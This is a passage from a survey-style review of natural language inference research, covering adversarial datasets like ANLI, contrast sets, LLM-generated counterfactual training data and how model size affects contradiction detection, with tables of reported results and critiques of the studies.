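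Training on a random sample of all the questions these workers wrote usually worked better than training on a sample of only those that fooled the model, scoring 30.3% instead of 23.5% on the biomedical questions. This seems to conflict with the ANLI paper, in which examples verified to have fooled the model were more valuable than an equal number of other examples. The results probably differ because ANLI's test sets consist entirely of examples that fooled the model. The labels of ANLI's other examples are also less reliable, since most were not checked.

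The findings of Kaushik et al. and Wallace et al. also conflict less than they seem to. Kaushik's experiment had a single round, and ordinary data gave better results in the early rounds of Wallace's longer study too. Wallace's gains were on the passages used in training, while Kaushik's losses were on other datasets. Mixing adversarial questions with the original training data removed some of the losses, which may be why ANLI did so little harm to accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI when the researchers trained on all three.

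The choice of target model also affects ANLI as a test. After training on all three rounds, BERT scored 49.0% on round 2 and 46.1% on round 3, slightly above RoBERTa's 48.9% and 44.4%, although RoBERTa was 5 points better on MultiNLI. Bowman and Dahl's objection to tests built from model errors applies here, since RoBERTa ranks lower partly because writers had searched for its mistakes and not for BERT's. Adversarial data can still help a model that nobody tried to fool. ALBERT, a relative of BERT, scored 85.8% on Wallace's test set after training on the dynamic data and 83.1% after training on the ordinary data, a gain of 2.7 points, about half of RoBERTa's.

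A current model shows a similar pattern. Boufouss and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5 with only 0.8 billion parameters on ANLI's full text, and it scored 70.4%, 57.2% and 55.3% on the three rounds. It was 3 points behind the original RoBERTa result on round 1 but 8 and 11 points ahead on rounds 2 and 3, in which RoBERTa was the target. Comparisons between papers are rough because training differs, and the team's own RoBERTa model did much worse than the original on every round. But Qwen3.5's lead over that model was also larger on rounds 2 and 3. This suggests that the later rounds are probably hard partly because of weaknesses specific to RoBERTa. Finding out which contradictions still fool a model from 2026 would require a new round with that model as the target.

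## Retraining on generated examples: contrast sets and selected model failures

Collecting examples from people who try to fool a model is slow, and the examples depend on which model they were trying to fool. Since 2025, several researchers have instead used large language models to write or edit training examples. A language model can make thousands of small label-changing edits in an hour or two, which are the edits that matter for subtle contradictions. It is harder to tell whether retraining on them makes a model better at detecting contradictions or only teaches it the generator's writing patterns.

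### Getting every member of a group right

A contrast set is a group of near-identical examples whose correct labels differ. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends that dataset makers build these groups by hand, making small changes to test set examples. They do this without using a model, so the edits, unlike the examples in ANLI, don't target a particular model's weaknesses.

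They built contrast sets for ten datasets. The closest to NLI is PERSPECTRUM, in which a model decides whether a statement supports or opposes a claim. Here is one pair, slightly reworded:

| | Claim | Statement | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Pupils should wear uniforms at school. | Uniforms emphasise the social divisions they are supposed to remove. | Against |
| Edited | Schools should ban uniforms. | Uniforms emphasise the social divisions they are supposed to remove. | For |

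A model that relies only on the statement's critical tone will answer "against" both times. It will get half the examples right without using the meaning of either claim. The consistency measure counts a group as correct only if the model gets every member right, so this model would score zero.

RoBERTa scored 90.3% on the original PERSPECTRUM test set and 85.7% on the edited examples, with a consistency of 78.8%. When the researchers tested themselves on a sample, they scored 91.5% on the original examples and 90.3% on the edited ones, so the edits made the task only slightly harder for people. Consistency depends on the size of the groups. A model that gets each example right 90% of the time, independently of the others, will get both examples right in 81% of pairs but all five right in only 59% of groups of five.

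Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can reveal a weakness but can't prove that a model has none, because they include only a few of the possible edits. Gupta and colleagues found that a larger model, Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters, was still much less accurate on whole groups than on the original examples alone. Prompting it to reason step by step didn't raise its consistency on any dataset, but taking a vote among several chains of reasoning helped on two.

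### The dispute over counterfactual training data

Training data built from the same kind of edits is called counterfactually augmented data. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton made the best-known NLI version. *PairCFR* (2024) describes how annotators took an SNLI pair and changed the premise or the hypothesis to produce each of the other two labels. Suppose the premise is "A man is playing a cello" and the hypothesis is "A man is playing an instrument". Changing the hypothesis to "A man is playing a drum" makes a contradiction, and so does changing the premise to "A man is asleep beside a cello". Two more edits make neutral pairs. The dataset has 2,266 original pairs and 9,064 edited ones.

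*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) reports that models trained on the augmented data did no better on other data than models trained on a similar amount of ordinary data. Some were less robust to challenge examples. Matching the amount of data made the test fair, since five times as many examples might help whatever they contained. The augmented data still looks like good training for detecting subtle contradictions, because the model has to change its answer when the meaning changes, whereas training on synonyms can teach a model to ignore small changes of meaning.

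Joshi and He studied the same problem in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021). A likely cause is that the edits lack variety. Someone told to change as little as possible may keep making the same few edits, such as adding "not" or replacing "man" with "woman", and a model learns little from these about dates or place names. Four edits of one sentence also cover fewer situations than four unrelated sentences.

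The benefit also depends on who wrote the test. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that, for film reviews, models trained on human-written counterfactuals did best on human-written counterfactual tests, possibly because the two were similar in style. Machine-written counterfactuals worked better on most tests from other sources. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) trained NLI models on counterfactuals written by language models and tested them on human-written ones. Accuracy fell consistently in English, but training in several languages at once raised it in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

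### Three thousand edits by Gemini

Lin (2025) reports better results in *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets*. He took 500 examples of each label from SNLI's test set and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite each hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, producing 3,000 edited pairs in 90 minutes. He checked a tenth of them by hand, then added all 3,000 to SNLI's 550,000 training pairs and trained ELECTRA-small on the combined data.

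| Test set | All labels, before | All labels, after | Contradictions, before | Contradictions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI test | 89.0% | 89.1% | 91.3% | 91.6% |
| Original contrast set | 83.2% | 90.6% | 82.8% | 90.8% |
| New contrast set | 85.0% | 87.9% | 83.4% | 88.9% |

The model had trained on the pairs in the original contrast set, so its 8-point gain on contradictions there is not evidence of generalisation. The 5.5-point gain on the new set is more informative. Across all labels in the new set, the retrained model corrected 141 of the earlier model's errors and made 52 new ones, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. On the ordinary test set, it corrected 198 errors and made 190 new ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

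Lin also gives error rates for each kind of edit. These show how Gemini made a pair, and not which wrong label the model chose:

| Edit | Original set, before | Original set, after | New set, before | New set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment turned into contradiction | 5.8% | 2.6% | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| Neutral turned into contradiction | 28.6% | 15.8% | 25.8% | 18.8% |

The correct label for the pairs in all four columns is contradiction, but the model missed far more of those that started out neutral. An entailed hypothesis repeats something from the premise, so changing one stated fact is enough to contradict it, whereas a neutral hypothesis adds something new. For example, the premise might describe a man drinking juice in a café, and the neutral hypothesis might say he is waiting there for his daughter. Gemini might change this to "The man is waiting for his daughter in the car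 park". This contradicts the premise about where he is, but the premise still doesn't mention a daughter, so the model may answer "neutral".

Real errors in summaries and chatbot replies often mix false and unsupported details like this, so the higher error rate is more worrying. On the new set, retraining removed about half the errors on edited entailments but only about a quarter of those on edited neutral pairs. Some of the remaining errors may come from Gemini, because a neutral hypothesis is also harder to turn into a clear contradiction than an entailed one.

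One error that retraining corrected involves counting. In the premise, three children hold a boy's arms while another boy shoots a water gun at him, and the hypothesis is that fewer than four children are present. The first model answered "entailment", perhaps because of the word "three", and the retrained model answered "contradiction". But retraining also led the model to find some contradictions where there were none. For example, when the premise was about two children running past a dinosaur in the woods, the retrained model wrongly labelled a sentence about a zoo's new animatronic dinosaur a contradiction.

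Gains elsewhere may be smaller for two reasons. Lin's prompt for turning entailments into contradictions required the result to "be obvious and leave no room for ambiguity", so although the edits are small, the contradictions are probably plainer than many real ones. He also made the training edits from test examples, so the retrained model had seen premises from the ordinary test set. He doesn't describe how he made the new contrast set, but if it uses the same premises, some of the 5.5-point gain may come from familiarity with them.

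### A hundred hand-made contradictions

*Teaching a Language Model to Distinguish Between Similar Details* (Achard, 2024), a smaller study that uses no machine-written text, found that ELECTRA-small missed contradictions more often when the two sentences had similar words. Achard made 100 test examples by altering contradictions from SNLI so that the premise and hypothesis became more alike but still contradicted each other. In one example, the hypothesis puts a worker in a restaurant. When Achard changed the premise from a worker outside the restaurant to a worker on top of it, the model's answer changed from "contradiction" to "entailment".

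The model got 62% of the 100 examples right. Achard then made another 100 from the training set and fine-tuned the model in several ways:

| Fine-tuning data | SNLI test | Most similar SNLI contradictions | Hand-made contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 91.2% | 62% |
| 300 ordinary examples | 89.1% | 90.6% | 62% |
| 100 hand-made contradictions | 88.4% | 93.7% | 72% |
| 100 hand-made contradictions and 200 ordinary examples of the other labels | 88.9% | 92.9% | 75% |

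The middle column is useful because Achard did not write or alter those pairs. They are the SNLI contradictions whose sentences have the most similar average word representations, so his writing habits can't explain the gain from 91.2% to 92.9%. However, the last two columns contain only contradictions, so a model can improve on them just by answering "contradiction" more often. This probably explains why fine-tuning on contradictions alone gave the best result in the middle column and the worst on the full test set. Balancing the labels reduced the problem. With only 100 hand-made test examples, the 13-point gain could easily be several points too high or too low.

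### Changing the premise, and the cost of forgetting

Lin's edits change the hypothesis, so a model could learn how Gemini writes contradictions without comparing the two sentences. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) keeps the hypothesis and changes the premise. In one example, the hypothesis is "The boys are outside", and the edited premise puts them on a trampoline inside. Each hypothesis appears once with its old label and once with a new one, so a model can't predict the label from the hypothesis alone.

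He selected hypotheses that contain the strongest shortcuts in SNLI, using this score for a two-word phrase w and a label l:

score(w, l) = log(count(w, l)) × log(P(l | w) / P(l))

The first factor measures how often the phrase occurs with the label, and the second measures how much the phrase raises the label's probability. "Nobody is" occurs in 1,784 contradictions and never with another label, so it scores about 8.3. "In the" occurs 33,127 times, but only 42% of those uses are in contradictions, not far above the third expected by chance, so it scores about 2.2. Without the logarithm in the first factor, "in the" would rank above "nobody is".

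OpenAI's GPT-5-mini edited the premises, and a pair was kept only if both GPT-5-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash approved it. Román Jaimes then fine-tuned an ELECTRA-small model that he had already trained on SNLI:

| Fine-tuning | SNLI accuracy | Contrast set accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Contrast pairs only | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Contrast pairs and an equal number of ordinary pairs | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

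The gains in consistency and accuracy are the same improvement, although the gain in consistency looks twice as large. Each group has two members. If the model never gets both wrong, each error makes a different group inconsistent, so an error rate of 18.4% gives a consistency of 100 − 2 × 18.4 = 63.2%. Actual consistency was 63.5%, so the model got both members wrong in almost no groups. If its errors were independent, it would get both wrong in about 3% of groups. The model probably often gave the same answer before and after the edit, which is the insensitivity that makes models miss subtle contradictions.

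Fine-tuning only on contrast pairs lowered the model's SNLI score by 5.3 points. Román Jaimes calls this catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns from new data. A simpler explanation for some of the loss is that the model may have learned to answer "neutral" less often, since only a sixth of the contrast examples are neutral, compared with a third of SNLI. Mixing in a fresh sample of ordinary pairs for each pass through the data removed most of the loss without reducing consistency.

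The instructions to the judges create another problem for contradiction detection, because judges must treat the premise as a complete description and assume that any person or object it doesn't mention is absent from the scene. This convention suits photo captions but not news articles. If a summary mentions a witness whom the article leaves out, the correct label is usually neutral, but a model trained on this convention may label it a contradiction.

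### Choosing which failures to train on

The methods so far make edits without checking whether the model needs them. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Fail On*, have a language model write new hypotheses, keep those that fool the target model, and try to learn which kinds of failure are most useful for retraining. Each round has eight steps:

1. **Retrieval.** For each premise, the program finds similar SNLI premises with their hypotheses, usually two for each label. Similarity of meaning counts for 83% of the ranking score and shared words for 17%.
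2. **Generation.** Llama 4 Scout reads these examples and writes a hypothesis to fit a given label.
3. **Filtering.** The target model labels the new pair. The program discards the pair if the model gets it right.
4. **Judging.** Gemma 3, Phi-4 and Qwen3 each label the pair. It stays only if all three choose the intended label.
5. **Clustering.** The program groups similar failures. A group might contain negation errors or mismatched names, for instance, but nobody labels the groups.
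6. **Selection.** A contextual bandit, a program that learns from rewards which options to choose in which circumstances, picks some of the groups. It considers features such as a group's size, the model's average loss on it and how new it is.
7. **Mixing.** The target model trains on the chosen failures together with ordinary SNLI pairs.
8. **Reward.** The bandit receives a reward based on how the retrained model performs, and adjusts its choices for the next round.

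The reward is:

G = gain on hard validation examples − β_f × loss on ordinary ones − β_c × share of the data budget used

The weights β_f and β_c set how much forgetting and extra data reduce the reward. Suppose accuracy rises by 3 points on hard examples and falls by 1 point on ordinary ones, and the bandit uses half its budget. With β_f = 1 and β_c = 0.01, the reward is 0.03 − 0.01 − 0.005 = 0.015. If this is higher than the recent average, the bandit becomes more likely to choose similar groups again. Every group chosen in a round gets the same reward, so a group that didn't help can be rewarded because another one did.

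The main target model was RoBERTa-base, and its accuracy rose on all three NLI test sets. The table also gives the results when the researchers removed or replaced one part of the method:

| Version | SNLI | ANLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 88.5% | 75.0% | 54.7% |
| Full method | 92.6% | 81.0% | 72.0% |
| Random groups instead of the bandit's choices | 89.7% | 76.5% | 66.2% |
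| Groups with the highest loss | 91.0% | 78.5% | 69.7% |
| No grouping | 90.9% | 78.2% | 69.1% |
| No judges | 91.7% | 78.9% | 70.0% |
| No filtering by the target model | 89.2% | 76.9% | 66.5% |
| No retrieved examples | 88.2% | 76.3% | 67.9% |
| No ordinary data mixed in | 90.5% | 79.1% | 69.2% |

On these figures, every part helps and filtering by the target model is among the most important, but the bandit's contribution is doubtful. *VAULT* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described a version with no grouping or bandit and reported final accuracies of 92.60%, 80.95% and 71.99%, exactly the figures the 2026 paper gives for the full method. If the simpler version already achieved these, the bandit added nothing, which contradicts the table, where removing it lowers accuracy by 1.6 to 5.8 points.

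The model in the last row shows no sign of forgetting. After training only on its own failures, RoBERTa scored 2 points higher on SNLI than before, whereas Román Jaimes's model lost 5 points when trained without ordinary data. Adding ordinary examples improved Kazoom's model further, but the best proportion is unclear because *VAULT* describes it both as one ordinary example for every four generated ones and as four ordinary examples for every generated one.

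### What the unusual baselines measure

RoBERTa-base normally scores far above 54.7% on MultiNLI when trained on that dataset. The starting model here had trained only on SNLI, and the generated data also came from SNLI premises. The MultiNLI and ANLI figures therefore measure transfer to other datasets, which helps explain the low MultiNLI score.

It is still out of line with the other models in the same paper. Kazoom and colleagues also retrained four others, from the small SmolLM2 to RoBERTa-large:

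| Model | MultiNLI before | MultiNLI after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 61.9% | 66.7% | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.8% | 69.5% | 4.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 54.7% | 72.0% | 17.3 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 66.7% | 71.4% | 4.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.1% | 72.9% | 4.8 |

All five end up within about 6 points of each other, so the 17-point gain mostly reflects RoBERTa-base's low starting point. About 5 points is a better estimate of the method's effect. Even that gain may not be due to the choice of failures, because RoBERTa-base reached 68.4% after training on simple paraphrases. In another table in the same paper, it reaches only 50.0% after paraphrase training, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

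The ANLI baseline of 75.0% is suspiciously high. In the original ANLI experiments, a larger RoBERTa scored only 53.7% on the test set, even after training on ANLI. Kazoom's results table also lists a T5 model with 11 billion parameters, trained on 685,000 machine-written NLI pairs, that scored 57.9% on ANLI and 91.8% on MultiNLI. The baseline, a small model trained only on SNLI, should not beat that model by 17 points on ANLI while trailing it by 37 on MultiNLI. The researchers may have used an easier subset or a different scoring method, but they don't say which rounds they tested. The 6-point gain may be real on their version of the test, but it can't be compared with other ANLI results.

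They also applied the method to FEVER, with claims instead of hypotheses. RoBERTa-large labelled 82.5% of test claims correctly, compared with 80.2% for BEVERS, the best earlier system they list. Its FEVER score, which also requires the right evidence, was 79.9%, compared with 77.7%. They give no result for the same RoBERTa-large system trained without the selected failures, so the lead over BEVERS could come from other parts of the system, such as how it finds evidence.

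### Wrong labels and a shared style

A language model asked for a contradiction sometimes writes something else. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave several models the same instructions as SNLI's crowd workers and checked 300 pairs from each by hand. They agreed with the intended label for all of GPT-4's contradictions but only 84% of its entailments. For Google's PaLM 2, they agreed with 79% of the contradictions and 62% of the entailments. GPT-4's perfect score on contradictions is less impressive because it could invent a new scene, which leaves less room for error than a contradiction that rests on one small detail. For a premise about two women hiking, for example, it wrote that two women were swimming in a pool.

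Keeping only the pairs that a model seems to get wrong increases the share of wrong labels. Suppose a generator mislabels 50 of 1,000 pairs, and the target model gives the truly correct answer 90% of the time. The model will fail on about 95 of the 950 correctly labelled pairs. It will also seem to fail on about 45 of the 50 mislabelled pairs, because its correct answer doesn't match the wrong label. Nearly a third of the apparent failures would have wrong labels, compared with 5% of the original pairs.

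When Gemma 3 was the only judge in Kazoom's method, 16,147 pairs passed, and the retrained model scored 91.0% on SNLI. When all three judges had to agree, only 6,438 pairs passed, but the score rose to 92.1%. The two extra judges rejected 60% of the pairs that Gemma had accepted. Many of those pairs were probably mislabeled, but others may have been correct but difficult. Subtle contradictions are likely to be among the difficult pairs, so strict filtering may remove the examples a detector most needs. Having people revise and label machine-written pairs, as in WANLI, is slower but might keep more of these examples.

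Generated examples can teach a model the generator's word patterns even when the labels are correct. In the 133,629 training pairs that GPT-4 wrote for Proebsting and Poliak, the phrase "swimming in a pool" appears more than 10,000 times, nearly always to contradict the premise. A BERT model given only the hypotheses labelled between 86% and 96% of examples correctly on the three machine-written datasets they analysed in full, compared with 72% on SNLI. A simple classifier using only ten words exceeded 60% accuracy on each of the three.

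Kazoom and colleagues offer a proof that training on selected failures weakens shortcuts, but the proof assumes that shortcuts don't help on those failures. That assumption may be false if the generated hypotheses contain new words that give away the label. The sample contradictions in their paper include "The people are at a concert" and "The children are asleep". Both introduce a new scene, and the second mentions sleep, one of the oldest giveaways of contradiction in SNLI.

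A shared style is most misleading when the same generator writes both the training and test examples, as in Lin's and Román Jaimes's experiments. Román Jaimes's fixed hypotheses prevent the simplest shortcut, but his model could still learn to recognise premises that GPT-5-mini had edited. Every edit changes the label, so the model could reverse the answer the hypothesis suggests without understanding the edit. Testing it on premises edited by people would show whether it does this. People wrote all of Kazoom's NLI test sets, so familiarity with Llama's style can't explain the gains on them. However, the results don't include separate accuracy for contradictions.

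## Model size: nineteen fine-tuned models and later large ones

Larger models make far fewer mistakes with antonyms, mutually exclusive words and swapped roles than the models tested in 2018 and 2019, but they still get many ANLI pairs wrong. Size also matters less than how recent a model is. On one set of contested pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model from 2026 did about as well as a 405-billion-parameter model from 2024.

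### Nineteen models, one recipe

Gupta and colleagues used the same 19 models they had attacked with word substitutions to check which test sets are still difficult. The models range from 60 million to 13 billion parameters and come from five families: T5, OPT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3. The researchers collected the combinations of training and test data used in 177 papers from 2020 to 2022, then fine-tuned every model on the same training sets, with three passes through the data. They ran most models three times with different random seeds and averaged the results, but ran models too big for a single graphics processor only once. The total of 51 runs per task implies that three of the 19 models were run only once, so the figures for the largest models are the least certain.

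The researchers counted challenge-set results only from models with at least 85% accuracy on ordinary test data, because weaker models are unlikely to be used in practice. The middle column below gives the best score among these models. The last column gives the scores of the 11-billion-parameter T5 when trained instead on WANLI's pairs, which a machine wrote and people revised.

| Test set | Best model trained on older datasets | T5-11B trained on WANLI |
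|---|---|---|
| Breaking NLI | 97.9% | 78.3% |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2% | 79.1% |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3% | 97.8% |
| ANLI round 1 | 66.0% | 70.1% |
| ANLI round 2 | 53.5% | 58.9% |
| ANLI round 3 | 49.6% | 52.7% |

Half of the pairs in each part of HANS are entailments, so a score of 70.3% on subsequences means that the model got at least 40.6% of the non-entailments right. BERT got 4% of them right in 2019. The minimum is 42.4% on constituents and 97.8% on lexical overlap, which includes swapped subjects and objects. BERT got 16% on each. The best models now rarely label "The doctor paid the actor" as entailed by "The actor paid the doctor", although HANS doesn't show whether they label the pair a contradiction or neutral. The paper also gives 98.9% for HANS as a whole, which must be a mistake, because the best scores on its three equal parts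 average 80.1%.

Models improved similarly on antonyms. On the antonym Stress Test, where every pair is a contradiction, the best model detected 89.1% of the contradictions, compared with 36.4% for the best of the six models tested in 2018. Some of the test's labels are wrong, so there is little room left for improvement.

Numbers and names remain harder for models. On a set of diagnostic pairs that experts sorted by the kind of inference they need, the best scores were 63.2% for numbers and intervals, 70.4% for named entities and 71.9% for reasoning about time. These categories are small. The scores for numbers suggest a total of 38 pairs, so one more correct answer would add almost 3 points. Still, the results agree with those from ANLI, where many contradictions depend on numbers or references to people.

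The last column of the table shows that scores depend on training data as well as model size. After training on WANLI, T5-11B scored 27 points higher on HANS subsequences than the best model trained on the older datasets. It also did better on every round of ANLI, but much worse on Breaking NLI.

### Where size helped and where it stopped

The appendix to the same study allows a comparison of ordinary SNLI accuracy at different sizes:

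| Family | SNLI accuracy, with number of parameters |
|---|---|
| T5 | 88.4% (60 million), 90.1% (222 million), 91.2% (737 million), 92.2% (2.8 billion), 92.1% (11.3 billion) |
| OPT | 86.2% (125 million), 90.4% (6.7 billion), 91.4% (12.8 billion) |
| GPT-2 | 88.7% (354 million), 89.2% (774 million) |
| RoBERTa | 90.4% (124 million), 91.6% (355 million) |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 92.2% (435 million) |

Making T5 almost 190 times larger removed about a third of its errors, but the last fourfold increase removed none. DeBERTa-v3, with 435 million parameters, matched the largest T5 models and beat an OPT model nearly 30 times its size. OPT and GPT-2 process text from left to right. RoBERTa and DeBERTa use the context on both sides of each word, which seems to suit comparing two complete sentences.

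Results on the challenge sets are much the same. The 435-million-parameter DeBERTa-v3 had the best score on HANS constituents, and the 2.8-billion-parameter T5 had the best on subsequences. The largest T5 led only on lexical overlap, where a 184-million-parameter DeBERTa-v3 trained on MultiNLI also reached 98.5%. That DeBERTa-v3 isn't much bigger than the BERT that failed badly in 2019, so better pretraining must explain most of the progress on swapped roles. Models of many types and sizes did well on Breaking NLI, but none of them did well on the third round of ANLI.

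Gupta and colleagues also rank models by how much accuracy they lose on a new test set, which can make small models look robust. The smallest OPT model lost the least on HANS subsequences of all the models trained on MultiNLI. It had less accuracy to lose because it scored only 74.4% on MultiNLI, and its 56.1% on HANS subsequences was barely better than guessing. For someone choosing a detector, the score on the new test set matters more than the drop.

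Larger models did clearly worse than smaller ones mainly in Gupta and colleagues' results on a different task, deciding whether two questions are duplicates. They used CheckList, a collection of 53 simple tests of particular abilities. In the OPT family, a step up in size lowered accuracy by at least 10 points on 38% of the tests. The figure was 23% for T5, 19% for GPT-2 and 2% for RoBERTa and DeBERTa, but the last two come in only two sizes, which leaves fewer chances for a drop. None of the 19 models got more than 60% on tests where the questions differ in a number, a first name or who is beating whom, and subtle contradictions depend on the same differences. However, these models had trained on pairs of questions, not NLI, so the failures may come from that training data.

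### Prompted models from 2024

Fine-tuning can hide differences between models, because even a small model learns a dataset's conventions from half a million examples. Madaan and colleagues tested base models without fine-tuning them on the task. Base models have learned to continue text but have not been trained to follow instructions. The test covered Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and three models from Mistral. Each prompt included a few worked examples, and the model's most probable answer letter counted as its prediction.

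Without examples, the models did poorly on SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS and ANLI. One example helped a lot, and the benefit levelled off at about ten. With examples, the larger models in each family did clearly better than the smaller ones. The three Llama models were trained on the same amount of text, so the difference between them can't come from more data and is some of the cleanest evidence that size itself helps.

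On the third round of ANLI, even the largest model scored no more than 70%, though this was far above the 49.6% scored by the best fine-tuned model in the study by Gupta and colleagues. The best models reached 80% to 90% on the other datasets. There was little room left for measurable improvement on MultiNLI, since the remaining "errors" that the researchers examined were all debatable. When human labels for a pair were split, larger models also gave the three labels probabilities closer to that split. Nie and colleagues had found no such trend with size in the models of 2020.

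Madaan and colleagues also trained two models from scratch, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The larger one began to improve on ANLI after about 250 billion tokens and overtook a fine-tuned BERT after 500 billion. The smaller one never did better than guessing on SNLI, MultiNLI or HANS. Meta's finished 8-billion-parameter model does much better, so small models seem to learn the task late in training. Comparing two sizes partway through training would exaggerate the larger one's advantage.

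### Models from 2025 and 2026

The newest scores by model size are in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* by Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026). They tested 13 instruction-tuned models on the 1,599 contested MultiNLI pairs that have 100 human labels each. The prompt contained no examples, and the models answered without reasoning first. The correct answer is the label most people chose. The last column covers only the pairs on which at least 80% of them agreed.

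| Model | Parameters | All contested pairs | At least 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8 billion | 43.0% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 billion | 48.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 69.3% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 69.6% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 72.6% | 93.1% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 5.1 billion | 61.4% | 74.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 8 billion | 63.9% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 12 billion | 70.2% | 93.1% |
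| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 25 billion | 68.9% | 89.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 75.0% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Not disclosed | 68.2% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Not disclosed | 71.9% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not disclosed | 71.3% | 92.4% |

In the Qwen family, going from 2 to 4 billion parameters added 21 points, and going from 4 to 27 billion added only 3. Gemma-4-26B-A4B did slightly worse than the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. As its name indicates, it uses only about 4 billion of its parameters at a time, so its total size overstates the computation behind each answer. Differences among the top models mean little, because Gemma-4-31B got just four more pairs right than Qwen3.5-27B did, out of the 289 implied by the percentages in the last column.

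Llama 3.1 405B matched the majority on 69.7% of the same contested pairs in 2024, about as often as the Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The prompts differed and the Llama model had no instruction tuning, but these differences probably don't hide a large benefit from having up to a hundred times as many parameters. The best score, 75.0%, is still below the 86% agreement between two human panels.

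The paper's data also imply a contradiction recall of 70.9% for Gemma-4-31B. Most people chose "contradiction" for 275 of the pairs, and Gemma gave the same label to 195 of them. On average, 62% of the people who labelled each of these pairs called it a contradiction, so Gemma agreed with the majority more often than a randomly chosen person would. These contradictions are contested rather than subtle, so the result is little evidence of how well Gemma would detect a changed date, which people would readily agree on.

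*The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) compares two sizes from each of three slightly older model families on ANLI. It reports third-round macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

| Family | Smaller model, no examples | Larger model, no examples | Smaller model, best prompt | Larger model, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (4 and 30 billion) | 47.0 | 60.5 | 53.2 | 64.1 |
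| Phi-4 (mini and full size) | 45.5 | 61.5 | 50.4 | 63.9 |
| Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion) | 46.5 | 60.0 | 51.9 | 66.8 |

The larger models lead by 13.5 to 16 points without examples and remain well ahead with them, so size still mattered a great deal on this harder dataset. The figures for the best prompts are slightly inflated, because Perez and colleagues chose those prompts from many after seeing the scores. Even so, a 27-billion-parameter model came close to 70%, which Llama 3.1 405B did not exceed.

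Neither study gives ANLI scores for contradictions alone. The closest evidence is from tests by Jayaweera and colleagues, where gpt-oss-120b did almost no better on ANLI contradictions than Llama 3.1 70B, even though gpt-oss-120b has more parameters and can reason before answering.

### Can a misleading explanation fool Gemma?

Chan and colleagues needed a reliable NLI model for their main experiment, in which a model tries to explain contradictions away. For example, if Cassie hates coffee but buys it every day, she may be buying it for her colleagues. Gemma-4-31B then judges whether the premise and the explanation together entail the hypothesis.

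To test the judge, the researchers used explanations that sound relevant but don't reconcile the premise with the hypothesis. In one pair, the premise is that many Americans in the Cold War suspected Communists of infiltrating Washington, and the hypothesis is that Communists assisted America's government. The misleading explanation says that "they" were eager to assist the government by reporting suspected Communists. It repeats words from the pair, but "they" refers to the Americans, not the Communists.

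Gemma wrongly accepted 4 of the 195 misleading explanations that GPT-5.6 Terra wrote (2.05%) and 3 of the 50 that the researchers wrote (6%). With only 50 human-written examples, the true rate for these could plausibly be anywhere between 1% and 17%.

Repeated words rarely pushed Gemma from "contradiction" to "entailment", which is a good result for a detector that must not certify false statements. However, Chan and colleagues counted an explanation as accepted only if Gemma's answer became "entailment". A misleading sentence that changed the answer to "neutral" therefore counted as a success for Gemma, even though a detector that reacts only to the contradiction label would then miss the contradiction.

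Gemma was less reliable on explanations that models had written to be useful. Two of the researchers independently judged 104 of these and agreed on 79, and Gemma matched their verdict on 82.3% of those 79. The misleading explanations were probably easier to judge because they were written to be useless, while an explanation meant to be useful can partly succeed.

### What else changes along with size

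A test set that has been public for years may be in a model's training data, and a larger model can memorise more of it. To check for this, Madaan and colleagues calculated how much of each test example lies in eight-token sequences that also occur in the training data. They removed the examples with the most overlap and compared the score on the rest with the score on the full set. A higher score on the full set would suggest that memorisation had helped. They found almost no difference, and HANS had hardly any overlap.

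The contamination check offers limited reassurance. It used the two models that the researchers had trained themselves, and the smaller one scored at chance on three of the datasets, so the check could not have found inflated scores there. Nearly every ANLI example overlapped with the training data, probably because ANLI takes so many of its premises from Wikipedia, and the few examples that didn't overlap gave erratic results. The check also doesn't cover the models of 2026, whose developers could have included SNLI, HANS or ANLI in the training data, deliberately or not.

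Developers may have deliberately included labelled NLI data in some models' training. Of the five families in the comparison of 19 models, only T5 was pretrained on labelled tasks as well as ordinary text, which could explain part of its lead over OPT on SNLI. Instruction tuning creates the same problem for newer models, because instruction collections often include older datasets.

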